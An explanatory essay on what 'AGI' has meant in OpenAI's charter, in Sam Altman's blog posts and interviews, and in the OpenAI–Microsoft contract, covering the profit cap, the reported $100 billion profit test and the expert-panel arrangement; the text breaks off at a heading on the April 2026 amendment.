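# What "AGI" means in Sam Altman's essays and in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

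## How a definition of AGI came to matter to OpenAI and Microsoft

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that can do roughly the whole range of things people can do with their minds, unlike a narrow program that can only play chess or recognize faces. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has had AGI as its stated goal since Sam Altman, who is now its chief executive, founded it in 2015 with Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its largest backer. From then until April 2026, the contract between the two companies contained terms, usually called the AGI clause, that made Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. A good deal of money and control therefore depended on the definition of a term that researchers had been able to leave vague.

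### The charter definition

OpenAI published its definition of AGI in April 2018 in its charter, a short statement of principles. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Most of the terms in this definition are open to interpretation.

"Highly autonomous" rules out a system that does excellent work only when a person breaks the job into pieces and checks each one. In January 2025, Time gave managing a complex coding project from start to finish as an example of what an AGI could do. But autonomy comes in degrees, and human employees have managers too, so it is unclear whether a system that works alone for two days and then needs someone to make a decision would count as highly autonomous.

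"Outperform humans" means doing better than humans, not just matching them, but it doesn't specify which humans. A program might beat the typical bookkeeper and lose to the best one. *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a 2026 Reuters column, raises a similar question by asking what "most people" means. The column describes systems that outperform most humans at economically valuable work, but OpenAI's definition describes systems that outperform humans at most such work. The slip is easy to make, but it changes the test from the share of work at which a system beats humans to the share of humans it beats.

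The main difficulty is measuring the share of work a system can do. In an invented economy of 100 workers, 40 do office work for $100,000 a year and 60 do physical work for $50,000. Suppose a system outperforms people at 90 percent of the office work but can't do any physical work. If "most" means more than half, the system isn't AGI when we count by workers, because it covers the work of only 36 out of 100. It is AGI when we count by pay, because it covers $3.6 million of the $7 million total, or about 51 percent. People who think OpenAI meant only computer work would put the figure at 90 percent and see the system as clearly AGI, while those who take "most" to mean "nearly all" would say it falls far short because it can't do physical work.

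People in the industry disagree about whether AGI has to include physical work. Time reported that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, doubted confident claims that AGI could be reached on current hardware, partly because of difficulties in robotics. Those difficulties are a reason for doubt only if an AGI has to be good at physical tasks.

"Economically valuable" adds a further problem, since the value of many jobs is hard to define, as Reuters points out. In its column, Reuters also questions whether anyone could measure a system's performance before its release, or where law or ethics slows its use. Releasing the system also changes the value of the work. Suppose that in the invented economy office pay falls to $70,000 once the system is on sale. Office work's share of the total, counted by pay, drops from 51 percent to about 43, so the same system was AGI on the day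 of its release but is not AGI a year later. Fixing wages at some base year would avoid this, but the charter has no base year or any other method of counting.

The common meaning of AGI is different. Fortune (2025) defined it as AI that can understand, learn and perform "any intellectual task that a human can do". This definition leaves out wages and physical work. It requires AI to match people at any intellectual task, whereas OpenAI's charter requires it to outperform them at most economically valuable work. A system could therefore meet either definition without meeting the other. One that equals people at every kind of thinking but has no body would meet the common definition, but would fail the charter's if we measure work by the number of people who do it. A fleet of machines for driving, cleaning and filing might meet the charter's definition without being able to follow a mathematical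 proof.

OpenAI did not keep to the charter's wording either. Its web page about its mission, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, uses the phrase "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which is much nearer to the common meaning. So when Altman wrote about AGI in January 2025, Time explained the term with the charter definition and VentureBeat (2025) with the looser one. Both correctly attributed their version to OpenAI.

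### A company with a limit on its profits

OpenAI began as a nonprofit because its founders did not want AGI to be anybody's private property. Many of the documents behind that choice became public in spring 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit in which Musk, who had left the board in 2018, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the nonprofit's mission. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes them. In June 2015 Altman proposed to Musk that a foundation should own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", with a group of five people deciding the unclear cases. The articles of incorporation from that December include a promise that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person". In September 2017, during talks about adding a for-profit company, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that the proposed structure could leave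 him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that OpenAI's goal was partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". OpenAI has since said that the talks failed because of this concern about control.

Most of this concerns control by one man or one rival laboratory, but the same reasoning applies to shareholders. Investors in an ordinary company own what the company makes. If it makes something that can do most paid work, they own a substitute for most of the labor force. In *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands…*, Kahn (2019) reports that Musk worried about a single company owning the intellectual property in AGI. In its charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power" and declared that its primary duty was to humanity.

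The nonprofit lacked money. OpenAI had come to think that reaching AGI would require ever larger amounts of computing, and it was competing with laboratories whose parent companies owned data centers. In March 2019 it announced a compromise, a "capped-profit" company named OpenAI LP, which took over most of the staff and could sell stakes to investors (OpenAI, 2019).

Under the cap, each investor agreed in advance to a maximum return, set as a multiple of the money invested, and anything the stake earned beyond that went to the nonprofit. The multiple was 100 for the first round of investors, and OpenAI expected to set it lower in later rounds. In TechCrunch's example, a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap had any effect. If it returned $5 billion, the nonprofit would collect the other $4 billion. A cap that high would hardly limit returns from an ordinary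 startup, but OpenAI expected success to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. On that assumption, nearly all of the value would go to the nonprofit.

The nonprofit's board kept control. Only a minority of its members could hold a financial stake in the company at any one time, and only members without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts. Investors and employees also had to sign an agreement that the company's obligation to the charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. The arrangement lasted until 2025, when OpenAI turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, as Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* recounts.

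In August 2018, Altman sent Musk a draft term sheet for investors. It opened with a boxed warning, quoted by The Verge, that investors could lose everything and would be wise to see their money "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could be sure how much money would matter once AGI existed. It also stated that the company might never make a profit and had no duty to try.

Some of that is what any lawyer writes to protect a company from disappointed investors. The line about money is more unusual. Ordinary caution covers the risk that the project fails and the investor gets nothing back, but the drafters also warned that if it succeeded, AGI might disturb the economy so deeply that a financial return would lose its point. Altman's covering email to Musk fits with this. He wrote that he did not plan to take any equity, but might want some if it turned out that OpenAI was not going to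 build AGI and was going to build "something valuable" instead. So in 2018 he could imagine a valuable product that fell short of AGI, whereas the contract with Microsoft later reportedly measured AGI by profits.

Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's money, found the term sheet less unusual than some others did. He called it a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure" and thought it conflicted with talk of a noble cause.

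### The licence to "pre-AGI technologies"

The profit cap limited how much money an investor could take out of OpenAI, but not what an investor could do with the technology. Microsoft, which sold software and cloud computing, was investing to get access to the technology, so the two companies needed a second limit, on how Microsoft could use it.

OpenAI (2019) announced on July 22 that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Brockman, who wrote the announcement, explained that the most obvious way to pay for research was to build a product, but that this would change the company's focus. OpenAI would instead "license some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Under this plan, anything short of AGI could go to Microsoft, while OpenAI would keep AGI itself.

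Kahn asked Brockman whether this contradicted OpenAI's founding ideals. Brockman said it did not, because OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology and would use the licences to pay for building AGI. Kahn also reported that Microsoft held a significant minority stake but was not part of the first investment round, in which returns were capped at 100 times the investment. OpenAI would not disclose Microsoft's cap. OpenAI argued that AGI was certain to be worth many times any cap, so most of the value would eventually reach humanity.

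The Reuters columnist suspects that keeping AGI out of the deal was an easy concession for Microsoft in 2019. That seems right, because few people then expected to have to apply the word to an actual product. Brockman's announcement included no test for applying it, but did add another description of AGI, as a system that masters more fields than any one human could, each to the level of a world expert, "like a tool which combines the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach". This is far more demanding than the charter's definition, since a system could take over most of the office work in the invented economy without matching a world expert in any field.

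The contract stayed private until the Musk trial. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that it runs to 36 pages and defines AGI in almost the same wording as the charter. Microsoft's rights could therefore depend on how "most" and "economically valuable" were interpreted. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, objects that companies whose agreement depends on knowing when AGI has arrived need a more concrete definition. OpenAI and Microsoft revised the terms more than once before dropping the clause in April 2026.

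After its first $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019, Microsoft added $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz. Microsoft confirmed the total only in the autumn of 2024, when it disclosed "total funding commitments of $13 billion" in a footnote to its quarterly accounts, GeekWire reported. CentrumXP, a Polish technology site, found in Microsoft's report for its 2026 fiscal year that the company had paid $11.9 billion of the $13 billion.

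Microsoft did not regard its funding of OpenAI as a donation, despite the advice in the purple box. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified at the trial that the funding had been commercial from the beginning. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 support his testimony. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that they set a target return of $92 billion, about seven times what Microsoft had put in.

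### Altman's essays and the three disputes

While the clause was in force, Altman published three essays on his personal blog that help show what he meant by AGI. In "The Intelligence Age", from September 2024, he looked past AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which he thought possible within "a few thousand days". Morris (2024) covered this for Fortune in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’ away*. In *Reflections*, posted on January 5, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". In *Three Observations*, from February 2025, he called AGI "a weakly defined term" and added a footnote denying that he meant to reinterpret the agreement with Microsoft.

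That a chief executive felt he needed such a footnote gives some idea of how entangled the essays and the contract had become. Three questions are in dispute:

- What did Altman mean by AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", given that OpenAI had described AGI in several ways that do not agree?
- What did the contract mean by AGI, both in 2019 and after the reported addition in 2023 of a test tied to about $100 billion in profits?
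- Did OpenAI stand to gain by declaring AGI, where a declaration is a formal decision by its board and not just an executive's remark in public?

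## What Altman meant by "AGI as we have traditionally understood it"

Altman did not explain the phrase, which comes near the end of *Reflections*, a post mostly about ChatGPT's growth and his dismissal and return in November 2023. Right after claiming that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, he predicted that in 2025 the first AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks by themselves, might "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". A paragraph later, he wrote that OpenAI was turning its aim "beyond that, to superintelligence in the true sense of the word".

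Some readers took Altman's claim that OpenAI knew how to build AGI to mean that it had already built it. OpenAI employees were posting teasers about new models that month, and rumors spread that the company already had AGI. On January 20 Fortune reported that Altman had denied this and asked people to cut their expectations "100x".

The other two essays give limited help in interpreting this phrase. *The Intelligence Age* (Altman, 2024) does not use the term AGI. It describes AI models that would act as "autonomous personal assistants" and later systems good enough to help build their own successors. It gives a rough date for superintelligence but does not define it. Only *Three Observations* defines AGI. Altman wrote there that OpenAI generally meant a system that "can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields".

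This essay contains the footnote about Microsoft, in which Altman denied any intention "to alter or interpret the definitions and processes" behind that relationship. He called the footnote silly, a precaution against journalists looking for clicks. But he also had some legal reason for caution, since he was the chief executive of one party to the contract and was publicly describing a term central to it. A lawyer for either side might have quoted him. The footnote makes the essays weaker evidence of what he thought, because it suggests that he was choosing his words about AGI with Microsoft in mind and may have had a more exact idea than he was willing to publish.

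### Four readings of the sentence

The charter definition is the obvious candidate. It was OpenAI's own and nearly seven years old, which fits "we" and "traditionally". Altman's references to workforces and company output fit too, because the charter defines AGI by the work it can do. Agents that changed the output of some companies in 2025 would fall far short of that definition, but Altman did not call those agents AGI. In a Bloomberg interview from about the same time, quoted by TIME, he said he expected AGI "during [Trump's] term", which runs until January 2029.

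On this reading, Altman's sentence was very bold. TIME cites a survey in which more than 2,700 AI researchers together put the chance that AI could outperform humans on most tasks by 2027 at 10 percent. Altman could be confident about the method without expecting AGI by then, so he and the researchers could both have been right. But the researchers would probably have given a higher number if they had thought that someone already had the method.

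Altman's remarks a month earlier are harder to reconcile with the charter. At the New York Times' DealBook Summit in December 2024, he guessed that AGI would arrive and "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way", as Heath reported for The Verge. The charter's AGI would be better than people at most paid work, so his guess fits that definition only if companies take years to adopt the technology. He may have expected that delay, since he wrote in *Three Observations* that the world "will not change all at once".

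Altman may instead have had in mind something like a competent employee, a reading supported by the phrases "human level" and "join the workforce". In *Three Observations* he described a software agent that could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience can do, on tasks of up to a couple of days. He then asked readers to imagine a million of them, and such agents in every field of knowledge work. Human level may well be part of what he meant by AGI, but this agent is only a step toward it. He wrote that it would need "lots of human supervision and direction" and would be "surprisingly bad" at some things, and he described the systems then coming into view only as ones that "start to point to AGI".

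A third reading makes AGI a point on a rising scale. "Planning for AGI and beyond", Altman's 2023 essay for OpenAI, describes the first AGI as "just a point along a continuum of intelligence". Everything in *Reflections* is compatible with this reading, including the aim "beyond that", but only because the reading rules out so little. It doesn't specify where on the scale AGI falls. Nobody can know how to build AGI without some idea of where that is, so one of the other readings has to supply the location.

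Altman may also have lowered the bar for AGI and begun using "superintelligence" for what AGI used to mean. The best evidence is the benefits he expected from each. OpenAI had written, in words quoted by TIME, that AGI could increase abundance, speed up the economy and help in "the discovery of new scientific knowledge". In *Reflections*, published in January, Altman attributed the abundance and faster science to superintelligence, and only agents in the workforce to AGI. But in *Three Observations*, published five weeks later in February, he expected much faster scientific progress and wrote that "this impact of AGI may surpass everything else", so any change he had made to the meaning of AGI did not last.

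Altman's phrase best fits a loose version of the charter definition, in which AGI is a system that can do most of what people are paid to do, probably at a computer, with no settled view on whether it must outperform them or only match them. This is an inference, and Altman's wording allows others. Al-Sibai, in *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Figured Out How to Build AGI*, found "a lot to unpack" in the sentence and counted it among the "rhetorical strategies" Altman had used to suggest that AGI was near. A phrase that readers can define as they like would serve that purpose well, whether or not Altman chose it for that reason.

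### Altman's descriptions of AGI, 2023 to 2026

After February 2025 Altman described AGI less and less. In his June essay "The Gentle Singularity", Altman (2025) mentioned it once, in passing, and wrote that OpenAI was "before anything else" a superintelligence research company. In August he dismissed the term on CNBC, according to the newsletter Enlightened Spectator, which took the remark from a report in Fortune.

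He made a bolder remark on the Big Technology podcast in December 2025, which Windows Central quotes in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. Google's Gemini 3 model had just put OpenAI into a "Code Red", according to *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math* (Kantrowitz, 2025), so Altman had some reason to sound confident. He made a similar claim in a Forbes profile in early 2026 and took it back a few days later. *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, in The Verge, quotes both versions.

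| Date | Occasion | What Altman said or wrote about AGI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | "Planning for AGI and beyond" | The first AGI is "just a point along a continuum of intelligence" | TIME |
| December 2024 | DealBook Summit | It will come sooner than most people think "and it will matter much less" | Heath |
| January 2025 | Bloomberg interview | It "has become a very sloppy term" | TIME |
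| January 2025 | *Reflections* | OpenAI knows how to build it "as we have traditionally understood it" | Altman |
| February 2025 | *Three Observations* | A system that works "at human level, in many fields" | *Three Observations* |
| June 2025 | "The Gentle Singularity" | In 2020, "something close to AGI by 2025" would have sounded remarkable | Altman |
| August 2025 | CNBC | "Not a super-useful term" | Enlightened Spectator |
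| December 2025 | Big Technology podcast | "We never defined that"; it "kinda went whooshing by"; "okay, fine, we built AGIs" | Windows Central |
| Early 2026 | Forbes profile | "We basically have built AGI, or very close to it"; later, "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" | *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* |

In June 2025 Altman also remarked that the same person often defines AGI differently. He is a good example.

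### Did the bar move down?

Critics argue that Altman made bolder claims about AGI by lowering the bar for what counted as AGI. Heath recalls that in 2023 OpenAI expected AGI to "elevate humanity" and "give everyone incredible new capabilities". By the end of 2024 Altman thought it would matter much less than people expected, and that many of the safety concerns "don't come at the AGI moment". Heath concluded that Altman was trying to lower expectations. The later claims were that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, then that it had something close to it, and then that it had built it without changing the world much. In July 2026 Fortune (2026) quoted Altman as saying "We are now, like, in the singularity". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that by September Brockman was welcoming people to "the AGI era". If a company can decide how much AGI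 has to do, it can reach AGI whenever it likes, and we can't learn anything about the technology from its announcement.

Gary Marcus, a prominent AI commentator, disputed Altman's claim but not his definition of AGI. TIME reports that Marcus did not accept that AGI was "basically a solved problem". Altman later conceded part of this, telling Forbes that achieving AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", though no big one. This remark and the January 2025 claim are the least consistent pair in the series, because a company that already knows how to build AGI would not need many breakthroughs to build it. Either Altman overstated what OpenAI knew in January 2025, or by 2026 he had a harder kind of AGI in mind, soon after proposing that everyone agree AGI had already gone by.

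In August, Altman said the term was not very useful. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, called this "a way for the company to steer clear of regulation", according to the Fortune report that Enlightened Spectator cites. Tegmark may be right, but Altman's remark is poor evidence for it, because Altman had already described the term as sloppy in January and weakly defined in February.

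Altman's defenders can reply that he had already acknowledged this difficulty in 2023, when he put AGI on a continuum. Suppose a system can do 20 percent of office work one year, 50 percent the next and 80 percent the year after. Someone who means the same thing by AGI throughout will first say that it is coming, then that we have something close, then that we more or less have it. Near the middle, his answer might change from day to day. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) gives a similar account of the Turing test, the idea that a machine counts as intelligent if it can pass for a person in conversation. It says the popular version of the test "went whooshing by" and daily life kept going. Altman used the same verb for AGI the following month.

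The defenders can also point out that people can change their minds about a thing without changing what its name means. A farmer who expects a 40-degree day to ruin the harvest, and then finds the harvest intact, has not redefined 40 degrees. So when Altman said that AGI would matter less, he may have been making a new forecast about the same AGI. That seems right, but only if AGI has a fixed definition, as 40 degrees does, and Altman said "we never defined that". He had a point if he meant the industry as a whole, but OpenAI had defined AGI in 2018.

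Most of the changes in the table are changes of emphasis. "Sloppy", "weakly defined", "not a super-useful term" and "very under-defined" are all the same complaint. The last phrase is from the December interview and appears in The Deep View's *Altman on OpenAI's IPO, jobs, AGI and GPT-6*. The singularity remark is less dramatic than it sounds, because Altman had written in June 2025 that "the singularity happens bit by bit", which implies that one can be in it without passing a particular threshold.

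*Three Observations* (February 2025) changed the charter's definition of AGI. A system now had to equal people in many fields, rather than outperform them at most economically valuable work, and it no longer had to be highly autonomous. For example, a system that equals people in 20 of 50 fields of work and beats them in none could meet the new definition but would fail the charter's. Altman did write "generally speaking", so perhaps he never intended it as a strict test.

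Altman also changed how he used "superintelligence". In the 2023 essay, it was a kind of AGI, and he described the danger of "a misaligned superintelligent AGI". By 2025, it was the stage after AGI, and he attached to it many of the hopes and fears he had earlier attached to AGI. The December 2025 proposal set the lowest bar for AGI, at or below what existing models could do, but he partly withdrew it within months. So the critics are right that he lowered the bar, though he did not do so steadily or always keep it low.

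### Limits on superintelligence

Altman, meanwhile, raised the bar for superintelligence. In September 2025 he expected AI to make discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own" within a couple of years. He told the German newspaper Die Welt that this would start to feel like something "we could properly call superintelligence" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Three months later, on the Big Technology podcast, he said a superintelligent system would be better than any person, even one with AI to help, at being President of the United States, running a major company or leading a very large scientific laboratory.

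The two tests can now give different results. In November 2026 an AI-written proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. The proof comes close to passing the test from Die Welt, but it has little to do with running a country. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman signed on November 30, 2026, still describes superintelligence as yet to come.

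They proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They want AI laboratories to agree on these limits, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Altman wrote in an accompanying post that the limits could rise "as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow", as quoted in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Under the proposal, developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

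Vagueness does more harm in a safety threshold than in a definition of AGI. A company can keep working while people argue about whether its model is AGI, but nobody can insist on safeguards if people cannot agree whether a model has passed the threshold. OpenAI does seem to want something measurable. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary that borrows OpenAI's title, notes that the company refers to perplexity as a standard for measuring progress. Perplexity usually means how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about ten. None of Altman's descriptions of AGI included a number. Downes still took the proposal as a fancy way of "saying there are no limits". The criticism has some force because a limit that may rise with confidence in safety restrains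 a company only if someone else decides how much confidence is justified.

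## What the contract meant by AGI, and where the $100 billion came from

From 2023, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to a figure of about $100 billion in profits. Altman himself never attached a number to AGI. The figure became the best-known fact about the contract, though many people got it wrong. The contract already defined AGI, and the companies reportedly kept that definition when they added the figure.

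### The 2019 definition

*Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes the 2019 contract's definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The charter says "systems" instead of "a system". This may only be a habit of drafting, but it could change whether OpenAI has reached AGI. In the invented economy of 100 workers, 40 in offices and 60 in physical jobs, suppose OpenAI has a program that outperforms 36 of the office workers and a separate robot that outperforms 30 of the physical workers. Together they cover 66 of the 100 jobs, which meets the charter's definition. Neither covers more than half the jobs alone, so OpenAI doesn't meet the contract's definition unless its lawyers can argue that a program and a robot sold together are one system.

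OpenAI's board decided whether a system met the definition. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes OpenAI's website: "The board determines when we've attained AGI". TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes the board as still having this power in September 2025. Both accounts date from years after the signing, so they are indirect evidence about 2019. Neither describes Microsoft as having a vote. Microsoft could presumably have argued in court that the board had misapplied the definition, and a judge would then have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" meant.

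Accounts also differ on what Microsoft stood to lose. OpenAI said on its website that an AGI system was "excluded from IP licenses", the licenses that let Microsoft use OpenAI's intellectual property. Willison writes that Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would be null and void. By OpenAI's account, Microsoft could keep selling products built on earlier models and would only miss out on the AGI itself, while by Willison's it would lose the earlier models too. OpenAI's wording is probably the better guide, because it matches the 2019 plan to license "pre-AGI technologies".

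The Musk trial made the definition public but did little to clarify it. The contract became public in early May 2026, as lawyers took the jury through a long series of legal documents. Lopatto wrote in The Verge that the jurors looked "as bored as I feel" (Lopatto and Field, 2026). The judge told jurors that "this isn't a technical case", and AGI came up constantly without anyone discussing it directly, as The Information reported on the day of the closing arguments.

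### The profit test

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that it owed its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits came to about $100 billion. Willison reproduces the passage. This test is usually called "sufficient AGI".

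The popular version is that the contract defined AGI as $100 billion in profits already earned, as in Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence*. Its writer, who could not open the original report, took the test to be OpenAI "generating at least $100 billion in profits" and assumed this meant annual profits. Since OpenAI had never made a profit, he concluded that the partnership would last "basically forever".

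The reported test was about the ability to earn $100 billion in profit, so OpenAI could have passed it while still losing money. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* points out that OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029, and infers that the threshold could be many years away. Losses are some evidence that a company's systems can't earn $100 billion, but they don't prove it, because a company can lose money by spending heavily on its next system.

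The profit cap applied to total returns, so the $100 billion was a total rather than an annual figure. The Information's sentence gives no period for earning it. A system that made $4 billion a year would need 25 years, and one that made $20 billion a year would need five. Few people would trust a 25-year forecast for software, so the two companies would have had to agree on how many years to forecast.

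The popular version also leaves out the rest of the definition. According to The Decoder, the agreement still required systems that could outperform people at most commercially valuable work, in addition to meeting the profit test. A very profitable chatbot that needed constant supervision would therefore have failed. A system that could do most jobs might have failed the profit test if rivals had copied it and driven its price down to what it cost to run.

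Whether OpenAI had to pass both tests is less clear. The Information's "only when" suggests that it did. TechRepublic, writing about the position in September 2025, mentions only the board's decision. WIRED published two accounts in 2025, one saying that the board's declaration was enough to cut Microsoft off and the other that OpenAI had to meet both tests. Perhaps the board had to apply both tests in making its decision, or perhaps each test ended different rights. The Information's account has the best evidence behind it because it came from OpenAI's own documents, but it is a journalist's one-sentence summary of an investor document and may not match the contract.

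Under the charter test, Microsoft could dispute the meaning of a few words and how good the system was. The profit test would also have let it counter OpenAI's forecast with its own. Microsoft knew a good deal about the costs and prices of OpenAI's models because it ran them in its data centers and sold products built on them.

According to The Decoder, a source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. That would make the AGI clause less important. But the claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's October 2025 announcement of its new agreement with Microsoft, which listed as a change that Microsoft's rights now cover "models post-AGI" (OpenAI, 2025). The change would have been unnecessary if Microsoft already had those rights.

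### Where the number may have come from

The $92 billion return that Microsoft was aiming for may explain the $100 billion. The $92 billion figure appears in a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board from Brad Smith, the company's president. When Musk's lawyer questioned him about the memo on the witness stand, Nadella confirmed the figures but said the return could just as easily have been zero. A footnote added an annual increase of 20 percent starting in 2025, which could roughly double the return within four years, GeekWire reported.

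The size of the return after each increase is easy to work out:

- one increase: $92 billion × 1.2 = about $110 billion
- two increases: about $132 billion
- three increases: about $159 billion
- four increases: about $191 billion

This assumes the increases compound. If each one were 20 percent of the original $92 billion, four of them would bring the return to only about $166 billion, less than double.

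The $92 billion may explain the "about $100 billion". This is an inference, but the numbers fit well. A return that starts at a fixed sum and then rises at a fixed rate looks more like a cap than a forecast, and Microsoft's returns had caps until the 2025 restructuring removed them. If $92 billion was Microsoft's cap, the other early investors would account for the remaining $8 billion or so. First-round returns were capped at 100 times the investment, so those investors would have needed to put in only about $80 million between them.

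If this is right, the threshold for AGI may have risen as well. According to The Information, the threshold was the maximum that OpenAI owed its earliest investors, which came to $100 billion. If the other investors' share stayed at $8 billion while Microsoft's cap rose, the threshold would have gone from $100 billion to about $118 billion after one annual increase and $199 billion after four. But the contract may have fixed the figure at signing. The difference had little time to matter, because the caps disappeared in October 2025, the year of the first increase.

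The threshold makes sense as a condition for leaving Microsoft behind, because the test was whether OpenAI's technology could earn enough to pay its investors everything they were due. In 2023 the financial columnist Matt Levine, whom Willison quotes, imagined OpenAI building a superintelligence, paying investors their capped return, saying "bye" and going back to working for humanity. Microsoft would have worried that OpenAI might leave without being able to pay.

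### Should profit have been the test?

Thurrott calls the profit test "patently ludicrous", arguing that AGI is a technical term and that people can find out whether a system qualifies by using it. If the companies wanted to tie their partnership to profits, they could have done so without mentioning AGI.

Profit is a poor measure of intelligence. It depends on prices, running costs and competition as well as on what a system can do. If a rival gave away an equally good model, OpenAI's profits might collapse, but its model would be no less intelligent.

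A contract needs a trigger that both sides can check. Reuters criticizes the original AGI clause as neither concrete nor easy to observe, and compares it with catastrophe bonds, whose investors take on the risk of a disaster such as a hurricane in exchange for payments. Some early bonds had vague terms, and after a hurricane in 2008 a reinsurer and its bondholders spent five years in a legal fight over what one bond covered. Newer bonds use triggers such as the wind speed at a particular place. Biotech mergers, similarly, may tie part of the price to whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date. These measures are imperfect, since high winds may do little damage and an approved drug may sell badly, but the parties accept them because they are hard to dispute.

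This is a good defense of a test based on profits already earned, which accountants can check. That was the popular version of the clause, the one people made fun of, and it would have been the better trigger. The defense is much weaker for the test the companies reportedly chose, which depends on the profits a system is able to earn. A bond that paid out whenever a storm was able to cause $10 billion of damage would similarly lead to years of legal disputes.

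The profit test protected Microsoft's investment, and Thurrott also thought the clause was "decidedly in Microsoft's favor". The charter definition still covered what the system could do. The companies mentioned AGI because OpenAI had promised to keep it out of private hands, and OpenAI would have abandoned that promise by agreeing to a clause purely about money.

### The expert panel

In October 2025 the companies adopted an arrangement closer to the drug-approval model, in which an outsider decides. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. On the published terms, the panel could rule only after OpenAI had made a declaration, so OpenAI could still choose when to seek a ruling, or whether to seek one at all.

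OpenAI and Microsoft did not publish who would sit on the panel or what evidence it would need. They gave no details of how they would choose its members, and OpenAI declined to add any when asked, according to The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. It was also unclear what definition of AGI the panel would use, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* points out. Altman himself called the term "hugely overloaded" that week. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, preferred to aim for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reports that they would "define what that means" when the time came, rather than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI.

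The restructuring made the profit test harder to interpret. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders now owned the same kind of ordinary stock, which rises in value with the company. There was no longer a maximum profit that OpenAI owed anyone. The companies might have dropped the test, kept the old dollar figure or written a new definition, but we can't tell which from their announcement.

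The announcement is clearer about what depended on AGI. Until AGI, Microsoft would have an exclusive license and exclusive rights to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through its cloud service, Azure. Its share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly about 20 percent, would last until the panel verified AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's research would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. "Research" meant the confidential methods behind the models, along with models that OpenAI built only for internal use. It did not include the architecture or weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of other models, and Microsoft kept its rights to those.

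Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032 whether or not AGI arrived. If the panel had verified AGI in mid-2027, Microsoft would have lost its exclusivity, its revenue share and its access to research methods, but it could have kept using new models, including the AGI itself, for another five years. AGI was the one thing OpenAI did not plan to license in 2019, but by October 2025 Microsoft was to get it too, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

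Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, it had to observe limits on computing power, which OpenAI described as far above what developers then used to train leading models.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, and it issued a joint statement with Microsoft in which they said their October terms had not changed. The statement, which Willison quotes, listed the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved AGI among the unchanged terms. It did not give the definition, so it shows only that the companies had kept whatever they agreed in October.

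### The amendment of April 2026

Altman had meanwhile told CNBC that AGI was a "near-term thing" and that OpenAI was therefore not making new deals that would end when it arrived, Reuters reports. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI also changed its existing deal with Microsoft.

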